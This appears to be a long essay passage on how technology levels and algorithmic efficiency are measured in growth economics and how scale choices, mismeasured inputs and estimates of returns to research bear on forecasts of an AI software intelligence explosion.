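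The argument also requires that growth theorists have not supplied a measure. Kenneth Boulding told an audience of economists in 1966 that he longed for a unit of knowledge, perhaps a "wit" to go with the "bit" of information theory, but that no practical one had emerged. Kurz found the situation much the same forty years later. Peter Howitt, who helped create the quality-step model of growth, agreed with the critics on this. *The knowledge economy/society* (Oxley, Walker and colleagues, 2008) quotes him as writing in 1996 that economists had no generally accepted empirical measure of the stock of technological knowledge or the rate of innovation.

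Such a measure also seems hard to construct. If economists add up what each person or firm knows, they count shared ideas many times over. Romer's 1986 model has this problem because it sums knowledge over firms that all have the same knowledge, so a hundred firms count as knowing a hundred times as much as one. Kurz adds that people believe things that contradict each other, and that knowing an old theory to be false is also a kind of knowledge.

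Ideas of different quality could still be added up if there were an accepted rate for converting one into another. Adam Smith and David Ricardo used wages to convert between kinds of labour. If a jeweller always earns twice as much as a porter, an hour of the jeweller's work counts as two hours of the porter's. Kurz asks whether knowledge has an equally stable conversion rate, and notes that Boulding and Kenneth Arrow doubted it.

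### What growth theorists can answer

Romer's later model, from 1990, does have a unit, one design. Kurz objects that counting blueprints means adding apples and pears without using prices. This is a fair criticism of a bare count, but not of the weighted count Q, in which each design is weighted in proportion to the capital that firms put into its type of machine, much as labour was weighted by relative wages.

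Within the theory, the production function also gives the total a meaning, at least for production. Since A multiplies labour, technology has doubled when half as many workers can produce the same output with the same capital. Anyone who rejects the production function, as Kurz does, will reject this definition too. A design's weight in research may still differ from its weight in production.

In his own, more general reply to Steedman, Devine pointed out that even behaviourist psychologists sometimes accept "intervening variables" that nobody measures, and that the Cambridge school of growth theory, which he associated with Steedman, also used concepts nobody could measure. The second remark proves little, since two theories can share a fault. The first is more useful, because a theory can connect research to output through an unmeasured A and still be tested against data on research and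 output. One must then ask which of the theory's conclusions depend on how one assigns numbers to A.

### Ranking and ratios

Some scales only put things in order. The Mohs scale ranks ten minerals by which ones scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and squaring the ten numbers would lose no information. Other scales, such as length, also support ratios, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether they are measured in metres or feet.

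If levels of technology could only be ranked, the growth equation would lose most of its content. Suppose β is 1 and research effort is constant, so researchers add the same amount to A every year. The table shows A over five years of this progress, along with a second set of labels, B = 2^A, for the same states of technology.

| Year | A | Growth of A | B = 2^A | Growth of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
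| 1 | 1 | | 2 | |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 33% | 16 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 25% | 32 | 100% |

Both sets of labels put the five states in the same order, but an economist using A would conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, and one using B would conclude that they are not.

The trick works for any positive β. Let B = exp(A^β). Then

dB/dt = βA^(β−1) B × dA/dt = βA^(β−1) B × δE^λ A^(1−β) = βδE^λ B

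The powers of A cancel, and B grows at the rate βδE^λ however large it becomes. Measuring technology by B instead of A therefore turns Jones's equation into one like Romer's, with no diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. If technology levels could only be ranked, A and B would be equally valid measures, and there would be no real difference between the two equations.

They did disagree about something, because output provides a scale. Doubling A has the same effect on production as doubling the workforce. B lacks this property, since doubling it from 16 to 32 in the table raises A only from 4 to 5, which increases production as much as adding a quarter more workers would.

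### Rescaling the growth equation

A scale that supports ratios still leaves some freedom. The choice of unit does no harm: if a forecaster sets A to 1 in 2020 instead of 2012, every value of A changes by the same factor, the constant δ absorbs it, and λ, β and r stay the same. Raising A to a power is a different matter. Write B = A^k, where k is any positive number (and not the constant in E = kA). B grows k times as fast as A, and A^(−β) equals B^(−β/k), so the growth equation becomes

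(dB/dt)/B = kδ E^λ B^(−β/k)

This has the same form as before, with the same λ, but β has become β/k, so the returns to research have changed from r = λ/β to kr.

Economists already use two scales that differ in this way, A and total factor productivity. Total factor productivity multiplies the combined inputs and equals A^(1−α). With α = 1/3, the exponent k is 2/3, so the r of 0.32 for American productivity is an r of 0.48 for A. Anyone comparing values of r from two studies has to check which scale each one uses.

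This matters more in the AI models because they compare r with 1. Chan and colleagues' worked example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and the number of automated researchers is proportional to A. If k is 1/2, B is the square root of A.

| | Technology measured by A | Technology measured by B = √A |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| β | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| Returns to research, r | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Researchers are proportional to | A | B² |
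| Growth rate is proportional to | A^0.39 | B^0.78 |

On the second scale r is well below 1, but progress still accelerates because the number of researchers is proportional to A, and therefore to B². Substituting this into the growth equation gives an exponent of 2 × 1.40 − 2.02 = 0.78. When B doubles, A quadruples, and the growth rate rises by 72% on either scale, since 2^0.78 = 4^0.39 ≈ 1.72. B takes about 7.9 months to double and another 4.6 to double again, and A quadruples in each of those periods.

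A forecaster who changes the scale of technology but forgets to change the link to researchers reaches the opposite conclusion. With researchers proportional to B, the exponent is 1.40 − 2.02 = −0.62, so the growth rate falls by 35% each time B doubles. The forecaster now predicts that progress will slow down, even though nothing about AI research has changed.

The test r > 1 is therefore correct only on a scale where research labour is proportional to technology. For labour proportional to A^m, the more general condition is mλ > β. Moving from A to B divides both m and β by k, so this condition gives the same result on every such scale.

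### Acceleration on a different scale

Taking the logarithm of A changes its measured growth more than raising A to a power does. If A doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, its logarithm to base 2 goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3. Exponential growth in A is linear growth in log A. Two people who watch the same AI systems appear on the same dates can therefore disagree about whether growth is explosive or steady, because one measures A and the other measures log A.

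Forecasters usually say that software progress accelerates when the growth rate of A rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines acceleration as self-sustaining if A's growth rate is higher when A is higher, with human labour and other outside inputs held fixed. This means that log A rises by more each year than it did the year before. Requiring the percentage growth rate of log A to rise would be a much stricter test. The definition therefore depends on the scale used to measure A, although raising A to a power does not change the result.

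The choice matters when people care about something other than A. Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while capabilities do not, for instance because capabilities have a hard ceiling. Suppose a capability index equals 100 × (1 − 1/A). It starts at 0 and reaches 50, 75 and 87.5 after the first three doublings of A. With the doubling times in Chan and colleagues' example, A accelerates while the index slows down, rising by 11 points a month during the first doubling, 7 during the second and less than 5 during the third.

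Whether this counts as an explosion depends on how much capability each point on the index represents. If the last few points separate a system that helps with research from one that replaces the researchers, the slowdown in the index should not reassure us.

Relabelling can't change when systems arrive or in what order. In the same example, software 512 times as efficient as today's arrives after about 17 months, whether a forecaster labels it 512, 22.6 (the square root) or 9 (the number of doublings). A forecast that gives a date for a system with a specified ability therefore avoids the dispute about scales, but it is hard to know which value of A corresponds to which ability.

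### Operations as a unit

A defender of the models of AI takeoff could reply that they have the unit growth theory lacks, because they measure algorithmic efficiency by the operations it saves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the training compute needed to match its pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) by a factor of 700, or by half about every nine months.

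This is a good answer to the objection as Kurz states it. A laboratory can check whether algorithmic efficiency has doubled by training a model, without counting ideas, deciding which are new or working out the union of what different people know. The definition also fixes the exponent, because replacing the 700-fold rise with its square root, about 26, would give the wrong figure for how much training compute a developer saves.

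Measuring algorithmic efficiency resembles Howitt's approach to knowledge in general. According to Oxley and colleagues, he defined knowledge through potentially observable behaviour, as the ability to carry out procedures with predictable effects on material objects. Algorithmic efficiency covers only one procedure, but it gives an amount for that procedure. The amount applies only to the chosen level of capability, and a different level may give a different factor.

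The unit doesn't determine how many researchers a doubling of A is equivalent to. Oxley and colleagues make a similar complaint about statistics of the "knowledge economy", in which agencies count computers and internet connections. Those counts don't measure what the users know. An operation is a good unit for training compute but may be a poor one for research.

As a rough calculation, suppose that developers follow a common rule of thumb and increase a model's size and its training data in the same proportion. A model half the size then needs only a quarter of the training operations, because half as much data passes through a network half as large, but each step of running it still takes half as many operations. If better methods allow a model half the size to reach the same level of ability, the training compute falls to a quarter and the company can run twice as many copies. Training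 efficiency has quadrupled and the number of researchers has doubled, so m is 1/2.

An m of 1/2 is below the threshold of 0.72 in Chan and colleagues' example, so each doubling of A would take 24% longer than the one before. The arithmetic is close to that of the mistaken calculation above, in which the forecaster made researchers proportional to the square root of A. Here the square root is correct because it describes how many copies the company can run. We cannot determine which of the two cases is real by choosing a convention about units.

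The calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast. The company could use the savings to train a more capable model, and presumably would if that were more valuable than doubling the number of copies. Developers also find ways, unrelated to training, to run models with less compute. But some improvements reduce the compute needed for training without making the model smaller, and these add no copies, so 1/2 is not a firm lower limit either.

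### Counting in researchers

Another way to fix the scale is to measure software by the research it can do. A system counts as 1,000 researchers if it contributes as much as 1,000 people. Lucas defined human capital in a similar way in 1988, with one worker who has a given amount of it equivalent to two workers who each have half as much. Kurz objects that Lucas also described human capital as an unobservable force and never explained how to measure it.

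AI companies are, in principle, better placed than Lucas to find a unit. They can give the same research problem to one copy of a new model and to growing teams of an old one, and see how many old copies it takes to match the new one. If it takes four, the new model is worth four of the old. If no number of old copies can solve the problem, the unit doesn't exist for that kind of work, however careful the measurement.

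*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures effective compute in researcher-equivalents. This departs from the usual definition because the compute runs automated researchers instead of training them. The model still contains a technology level, A, that obeys Jones's equation, but Tadepalli notes that A "has no natural units" and that data therefore cannot separately identify β and the elasticities that link A to what AI systems can do. Multiplying all of these parameters by the same number leaves every observable quantity unchanged, though certain ratios of them can be estimated directly.

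Efficiency, the research that one unit of compute can do on tasks AI already performs, shows how this works. Suppose it is proportional to A^m. If research effort grows at the rate n for long enough, A grows at the rate λn/β, as in Jones's model. Efficiency then grows at m times that rate, which is

mλ/β × n

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives mλ/β, the number to compare with 1. In a hypothetical case where efficiency grows by 50% a year and research effort by 40%, the ratio is 1.25. This calculation doesn't require measuring A or knowing m, λ or β separately.

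In this calculation, A is the sort of intervening variable Devine had in mind. It links research to efficiency, and how numbers are assigned to it doesn't affect the answer. Steedman's objection doesn't apply to the ratio, though it still applies to a statement such as "β is 1.01", which has no meaning until someone says what A measures.

The two quantities at the ends do need units. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli relies largely on published estimates of how much less compute algorithms need for a fixed set of tasks. The model is in researcher-equivalents and the data are in operations, so converting between them again takes judgement. Research effort also needs a unit, because forecasters estimate its effect on progress from the work of human researchers and then apply the estimate to automated ones. If they count an AI system as two researchers when it should count as one and a half,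 they will expect too much from it. A constant error affects only the speed of progress, but an error that grows as software improves changes m, and therefore the verdict.

### A calibration in index points

Cunningham and colleagues avoid counting researchers. In their basic model, better algorithms raise the capabilities of AI systems, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. They multiply the elasticities of these two steps, then add the direct effect of A on the discovery of further improvements, which is 1−β in Jones's equation. Progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1, so the product of the two elasticities has to exceed β.

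They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The index has no meaningful zero, like a temperature in Celsius, so a system that scores 150 is not 50% more capable than one that scores 100. They therefore use the effect of a one-point increase, and find that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A rough calculation from reported speed-ups of AI engineers gives about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, so on these figures AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

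The choice of index has no effect on this conclusion. Suppose that each doubling of A adds 5 points to the index. At the threshold of 15% per point, research productivity rises by a factor of 1.15^5, or 2.01, so it doubles along with A. At the observed 9% per point, it rises by a factor of only 1.54. If Epoch AI reported the same index in half-points, each doubling of A would add 10 of them, the threshold would be 7.2% per half-point, and the observed effect would be 4.4%. Research productivity would still rise by a factor of about 2 at the threshold (1.072^10) and 1.54 at the observed effect (1.044^10).

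The same holds if we stretch the index unevenly or replace it with METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), as long as the two measures rise and fall together smoothly. A point that is twice as hard to gain must then bring twice the proportional gain in productivity. An index that only ranks systems is therefore enough for the middle step.

This holds only if both steps refer to the same part of the index. Suppose a forecaster uses a figure of 5 points per doubling of A, taken from older models, when each doubling now adds 8. At 9% a point, research productivity rises by a factor of 1.09^8, or 1.99, per doubling. Using the old figure, almost the same rise would seem to require 15% a point. An outdated estimate of the first step can therefore lead the forecaster to miss an acceleration, or to predict one that won't happen, even though the index itself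 doesn't cause the error.

The comparison of 9% with 15% is also weak evidence for other reasons. Research productivity may rise less than engineers' speed, since a team that writes code twice as fast could still spend most of its time waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that both the data and the model are uncertain. They add that the effect of a point has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

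Cunningham and colleagues also list figures that AI companies could publish to improve the estimate. Most of these, such as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside a company and the fractions of its research budget that go to staff, data and compute, have ordinary units. The share of technical advances that AI systems produce does not. To report it, a company has to decide what counts as one advance, and whether a corrected data filter and a new network architecture should count the same.

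## Measuring technology as what the inputs leave unexplained

Economists can't measure the technology level A directly, so they infer it. They take the growth of output, subtract the part that growth in capital and labour can account for, and attribute the rest to technology. AI researchers infer algorithmic efficiency in almost the same way, by taking an improvement in performance and removing the part that extra training compute can account for. In both fields, an error in measuring the inputs causes an error in the estimate of A.

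### The Solow residual

Robert Solow published the standard method in 1957. He took the growth rate of output and subtracted α times the growth rate of capital and 1−α times the growth rate of labour, where α is the exponent on capital in the production function. Economists call the remainder the Solow residual, or total factor productivity growth. If firms pay capital and labour what they add to output, α equals capital's share of national income, which statisticians already record, so Solow did not have to estimate it from the growth data.

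Suppose that α is 1/3 and that in one year output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. Then

residual = 3% − (1/3 × 3% + 2/3 × 1%) = 1.33%

Because A multiplies only labour, A itself grows by 1.33% divided by 2/3, or 2%.

American output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow attributed seven eighths of the increase to technical change and the rest to additional capital. Moses Abramovitz had found a similar result a year earlier with data going back to the 1870s. Output per head had roughly quadrupled, while inputs per head had risen by only about 14%. He called the unexplained part a "measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. That part includes the effects of inventions, but also of schooling, better management and the movement of workers from farms to factories, along with any mistakes in the statistics.

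Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in 1967 that most of the residual came from mismeasured inputs. In the example, suppose the statisticians overlooked improvements in the quality of machines, so that capital really grew by 5%, and schooling that made the workforce more effective by another 0.5% a year. Inputs then account for 1/3 × 5% + 2/3 × 1.5%, or 2.67%, and the residual drops from 1.33% to 0.33%. In Jorgenson and Griliches's figures for the United States after 1945, inputs accounted for about half of output growth before such corrections and nearly all of it afterwards. Edward Denison objected to their correction for how intensively firms used their machines. Jorgenson and Griliches later accepted a smaller correction, which brought back a substantial residual.

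Economists still have disputes of this kind. Erdil and colleagues compare two studies of China. One used official output figures and found that total factor productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004. The other used a real output series with a higher figure for 1978 and found growth of about zero. At 3.6% a year, China would have been getting two and a half times as much output from the same inputs by the end of the period. Dividing these two growth rates by the growth of Chinese research therefore gives very different estimates of r.

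### Dividing performance by compute

AI researchers assume that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, A × T. To calculate A, they set it to 1 in a base year and work out how performance rises with training compute, T, under that year's methods. A for a later model is then the compute those methods would have needed to match its performance, divided by the compute the model actually used.

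For example, suppose a model trained with 10^22 operations performs as well as the old methods would have done with 10^24. Then

A = 10^24 / 10^22 = 100

If four years separate the two sets of methods, algorithmic efficiency has risen 3.2-fold a year.

Jorgenson and Griliches's point applies here too. Suppose the developer also spent 3 × 10^22 operations on having another model write training text, and outsiders did not count them. The real total is 4 × 10^22, so A is 25 instead of 100 and grew only 2.2-fold a year. Outsiders also overstate A if they leave out the compute for fine-tuning, or for a large model whose answers a smaller one learned to imitate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024. Output can be mismeasured too. If benchmark questions leak into the training data, the model's score rises without any gain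 in ability, and the division counts the increase as algorithmic progress.

Erdil and colleagues classify both total factor productivity and software efficiency as latent variables, which analysts infer through a model. They say researchers can infer software efficiency by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed benchmark score, or by fitting an equation to the performance of many systems to get an average A. Erdil and colleagues find neither method completely satisfactory, but consider both better than having no information.

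Solow could take α from the national accounts, but AI researchers have no comparable record of how much an extra unit of compute improves performance. They often have to estimate that relationship from the same models whose algorithmic efficiency they want to measure.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

For language models, the usual reference has been *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation in which performance depends on model size, data and the year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in pretraining (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*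 (2026) still gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, taken from a 2024 study.

Later estimates cover more than pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level on that scale fell. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues collect several other estimates. The table converts all the estimates to the factor by which the required compute falls in a year.

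| What the estimate covers | Central estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Training of image classifiers, 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| All software progress, in a 2025 forecast of METR's time horizon | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| All software progress, on the scale built from 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
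| All software progress, in an estimate from 2026 | 10 | none given |
| Only the part of pretraining progress that is the same at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 | none given |

Compounded over five years, algorithmic efficiency would rise about 140-fold at the first rate, 100,000-fold at a rate of 10, and about 50% at the last rate. The interval for the benchmark scale includes 1, which would mean no progress.

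Much of the disagreement is about what to count. An estimate from pretraining leaves out gains from fine-tuning and from the programs developers build around a model. Estimates from prices depend heavily on which inputs are accounted for. According to Tadepalli, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Part of this comes from cheaper hardware. Developers can also cut the running cost by a factor of ten by training a smaller model with roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute. An analyst who ignored both would credit algorithms with savings that came from better chips or larger training budgets. The estimate of 3.2 in the table removes the effect of hardware, but it comes from a small number of open models over less than two years.

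### From growth rates to returns to research

In Jones's model, A eventually grows r times as fast as research effort. The simplest way to estimate r is therefore to divide one growth rate by the other:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues use this method. They take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year and assume that research effort does too, so r is about 1.

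Tadepalli estimates the numerator by averaging four rates from the table: the ones for running open models, for pretraining, for image classifiers and for the part of pretraining progress that is the same at every scale. The first gets half the weight, because the number of automated researchers depends on how cheaply a company can run them, and the others get a sixth each. Tadepalli measures growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a tripling is 1.10. The average is 0.92. Research staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86, so

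r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52. The central value is above 1 only because of how Tadepalli weighted the four rates. With equal weights, the numerator would be 0.79 and r would be 0.92. Using only the rate for running open models gives 1.36, and using only the progress that is the same at every scale gives 0.10. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the model about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%.

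The denominator matters just as much. Research uses both staff and compute, so measuring research effort means combining their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending, because a company that minimises its costs will move money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount to research. An input that takes two thirds of the budget then has an elasticity of two thirds. Tadepalli gives one such calculation, in which compute takes about two thirds of the spending and grows by 1.3 log points a year, while staff takes the other third and grows by 0.85. Research effort then grows by 1.15 log points a year, and r falls from 1.07 to 0.80.

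Even 0.80 is too high for testing whether a software intelligence explosion would occur, because hardware stays fixed in that scenario and only labour grows. If labour can partly replace compute in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the number to compare with 1 is a third of 0.80, about 0.27. A forecaster who counts only staff as a research input gets a higher figure, because this credits the researchers with everything they learned from larger experiments.

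Companies' internal use of AI makes the denominator even harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this input out because they assume it was still a small share of spending. If its share were 5%, its growth alone would add 0.46 log points a year to research effort, and their r would fall from 1 to 0.73.

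### When dividing growth rates gives the wrong answer

The simple ratio works if A and research effort have both been growing at steady rates for a long time. It fails badly when effort has stopped growing, because A keeps rising and the forecaster has to divide by zero. Erdil and colleagues therefore go back to the growth equation and add up its effect over time. For two dates t₁ and t₂,

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βδ × (the sum of E^λ over the period)

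The right-hand side depends on all the research done in the period, not only on how fast research was growing. With enough measurements of A and E, a statistician can look for the values of λ and β that fit best.

There was enough data on the chess engine Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran on new versions. The number of tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. The full equation gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is 0.83. If these values are right, 23% growth in testing will eventually support only 19% growth in efficiency (0.83 × 23%). The 55% growth would then be temporary, whereas using the simple ratio means assuming it is permanent.

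Long series do not always help. Erdil and colleagues also examined American productivity and research from 1948 to 2014, which both rise so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. One can still estimate the ratio of λ to β, but for estimating the two separately, the 66 usable observations provide only about as much information as three would.

### Comparing the estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson divided the rate of software progress in several fields by the growth of research in each field. Davidson and Houlden started from computer vision and chose a range of values for their simulation.

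| Source and field | r | Interval or range | Measure of research effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of new versions | One program, with a large jump in 2020 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Research papers | Papers miss unpublished work in companies |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Research papers | Uses an average rate of progress |
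| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning | 1.2 to 1.9 | – | Research papers | Uses an average rate of progress |
| Davidson and Houlden, AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Research in computer vision | Extends one field to all AI software |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | – | 1–4 | Research in each field | Divides growth rates |
| Tadepalli, AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Company staff | Efficiency and staff data cover different years |

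For Ho and Whitfill's reinforcement learning estimate, the table gives the range in which Chan and colleagues place all three of their central values. Erdil and colleagues estimate 1.58 for the same field, with a 90% interval from 0.46 to 3.67.

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above it. The estimates are also not fully independent. Several rely on computer vision, so a mistake about how fast image classifiers improved would affect all of those in the same direction.

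Some of the underlying data are very thin. Outside chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of software progress for each field, and they measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They started with a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it with that one observation. For SAT solvers, programs that find out whether a logical formula can be true, they estimated an r of 3.5. They inferred the rate behind it, a doubling every two years, by combining the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance with a claim in one paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much progress as hardware.

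For linear programming, another kind of software for solving mathematical problems, r is about 1.1. Even within software, the central estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5. The intervals overlap, so some of this spread could be noise.

### Research productivity in different industries

Outside software, the differences are larger. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied several industries and the whole American economy. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries aren't counted as more research effort. For the whole economy, research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, a nearly thirtyfold increase, while total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year.

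Computer chips follow the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1. Research productivity in the growth equation is then δA^(−β), which falls β times as fast as A rises. Dividing the rate of decline by the growth rate of A therefore gives β, and r is 1/β.

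| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Whole American economy | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Corn yields | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but β is much smaller for chips because the number of transistors grew by about 35% a year. Ideas got harder to find with each doubling, and chip designers went through many more doublings.

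If effort grew by 5% a year in each field, the growth equation with these values would eventually give 25% annual growth in transistors per chip and 0.7% in corn yields. Part of the gap comes from how technology is measured, because changing its scale changes β, and it is unclear how many extra transistors correspond to one percent more corn. The choice of inputs also matters, since β for corn falls from 7.2 to 4.5 when Bloom and colleagues count a wider range of research. But neither adjustment obviously closes the gap, which counts against using one β for every kind of idea. An AI forecaster who uses a single β is averaging over data cleaning, network design and faster code, and the average can change when researchers move between them.

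Bloom and colleagues could study only cases where they could match research to its results. They wanted to include the falling price of light but did not know how to count all the relevant research, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall. Counting the research behind AI progress is similarly difficult, because companies use ideas from universities, competitors and other parts of computer science.

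### Software and compute rise together

Training compute has grown so regularly that statisticians have trouble separating its effect from that of better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If compute quadruples every year and scores on some test rise by 10 points a year, at least two explanations fit these facts equally well.

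| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Points from quadrupling compute | 5 | 8 |
| Points from better methods | 5 | 2 |
| Yearly growth of A | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| r, if staff grows as Tadepalli estimates | 1.6 | 0.4 |

In the first case, a year of better methods adds as many points as quadrupling compute, so A grows 4-fold. In the second, it adds only a quarter as many, so A grows by a factor of about 1.4, the fourth root of 4. If companies stopped increasing compute, scores would at first rise by 5 points a year in the first case and 2 in the second. Anyone forecasting a software intelligence explosion has to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, but the past trend combines them.

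Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez described a similar problem in economics in 1978. They showed that economists cannot infer both how easily firms can replace workers with machines and whether new technology favours machines or workers from a history of outputs, inputs and prices, unless they assume limits on how technology changes. If the share of income going to machines rises while machines become more plentiful, firms may find it easy to use them in place of workers, or recent inventions may have made machines more useful. Economists see only what one combination of inputs produced with each year's technology, not what a different combination would have produced.

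The usual solution is to assume that technology improves at a constant rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* makes a similar assumption. It could also compare large and small models from the same year, which helps to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. However, companies may use their best methods and data in their largest models, in which case the comparison attributes some of the software's effect to compute.

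Gundlach and colleagues add that growing compute may itself have caused much of the measured algorithmic progress, because some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. If so, A can rise just because companies use a known method in larger runs, and this part of the progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

### Whether the evidence supports the equation at all

Erdil and colleagues partly support sceptics who say there is little evidence that growth equations of this kind describe reality. When they fitted the growth equation to Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy, they got an r of about 0.25, reasonably close to the original 0.32. But they could not establish that research had affected productivity at all. A test of the hypothesis that λ is zero gave a p-value of 0.13, so data like these would not be unusual if research had no effect. They conclude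 that anyone who believes the growing number of researchers drove American productivity needs reasons from outside these data.

The evidence from chess is stronger, with a p-value of 0.004, but an equation that includes testing predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than one without it. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, since the developers may have run more tests when the engine looked promising.

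*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Davidson co-wrote with Chan and others, gives a reason for believing in λ that does not depend on historical statistics. It argues that progress would likely slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if the researchers worked ten times more slowly.

This is a good reason to think that λ is above zero. It isn't evidence about the size of r, because a company that lost nine tenths of its researchers would slow down whether r was 0.5 or 2. The reply therefore supports using a growth equation, but not a forecast that depends on r being above 1.

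Experiments could provide better evidence on λ, and Ho and Whitfill consider them the best way to make progress in the debate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve, perhaps using AI systems as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. To learn about β, a company would have to repeat the experiment after its software had improved and see how much less the same effort achieved.

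### Running old methods again

AI researchers can run experiments that economists cannot. Solow could not give the American workers of 1909 the machines of 1949, so he used income shares to estimate what additional capital would have done. An AI researcher who knows how developers trained a model in 2017 can train it again with ten times the compute, or compare the 2017 method with a newer one using the same amount of compute.

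To decide between the two explanations in the example, a researcher could train a model with the first year's method and the second year's compute. If the score rises by 5 points, the first explanation is right, and if it rises by 8, the second is. Gundlach and colleagues have retrained old designs with and without particular innovations for this purpose. The comparison is easier in chess, because old versions of Stockfish run on modern computers and can play against new ones.

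Such experiments are much cheaper at small scale than with the largest models, and researchers can reproduce only the methods that companies have published. They therefore have to extrapolate from smaller runs to estimate A for the most advanced systems.

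## Improvements that depend on the scale at which they are used

Extrapolating from small training runs to large ones works if a method saves the same proportion of compute in both. Effective compute, A × T, assumes that it does. Decades ago, economists questioned the same assumption about the technology level. Some inventions help only firms that own a lot of capital, or that already work in a particular way, so a single technology level applied equally to every firm misstates how much those inventions help.

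### Technology that suits only some producers

In the standard production function, a rise in the technology level A increases the output of a farm that ploughs with an ox by the same percentage as that of a farm with a tractor. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz objected to this in 1969. They saw a production function as a collection of separate techniques, each with its own ratio of machines to workers, and argued that progress in one technique may do little or nothing for the others. Economists call such progress localised. For example, a better gearbox for tractors does not help a farmer who ploughs with an ox.

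Susanto Basu and David Weil built a growth model on this idea in 1998. Each technology in it is appropriate to a certain amount of capital per worker, and rich countries develop the technologies that need the most capital. A poor country can copy all of them for free, but it cannot use them until it has accumulated the capital they need. Technology therefore spreads slowly in their model even without patents, secrecy or adoption costs.

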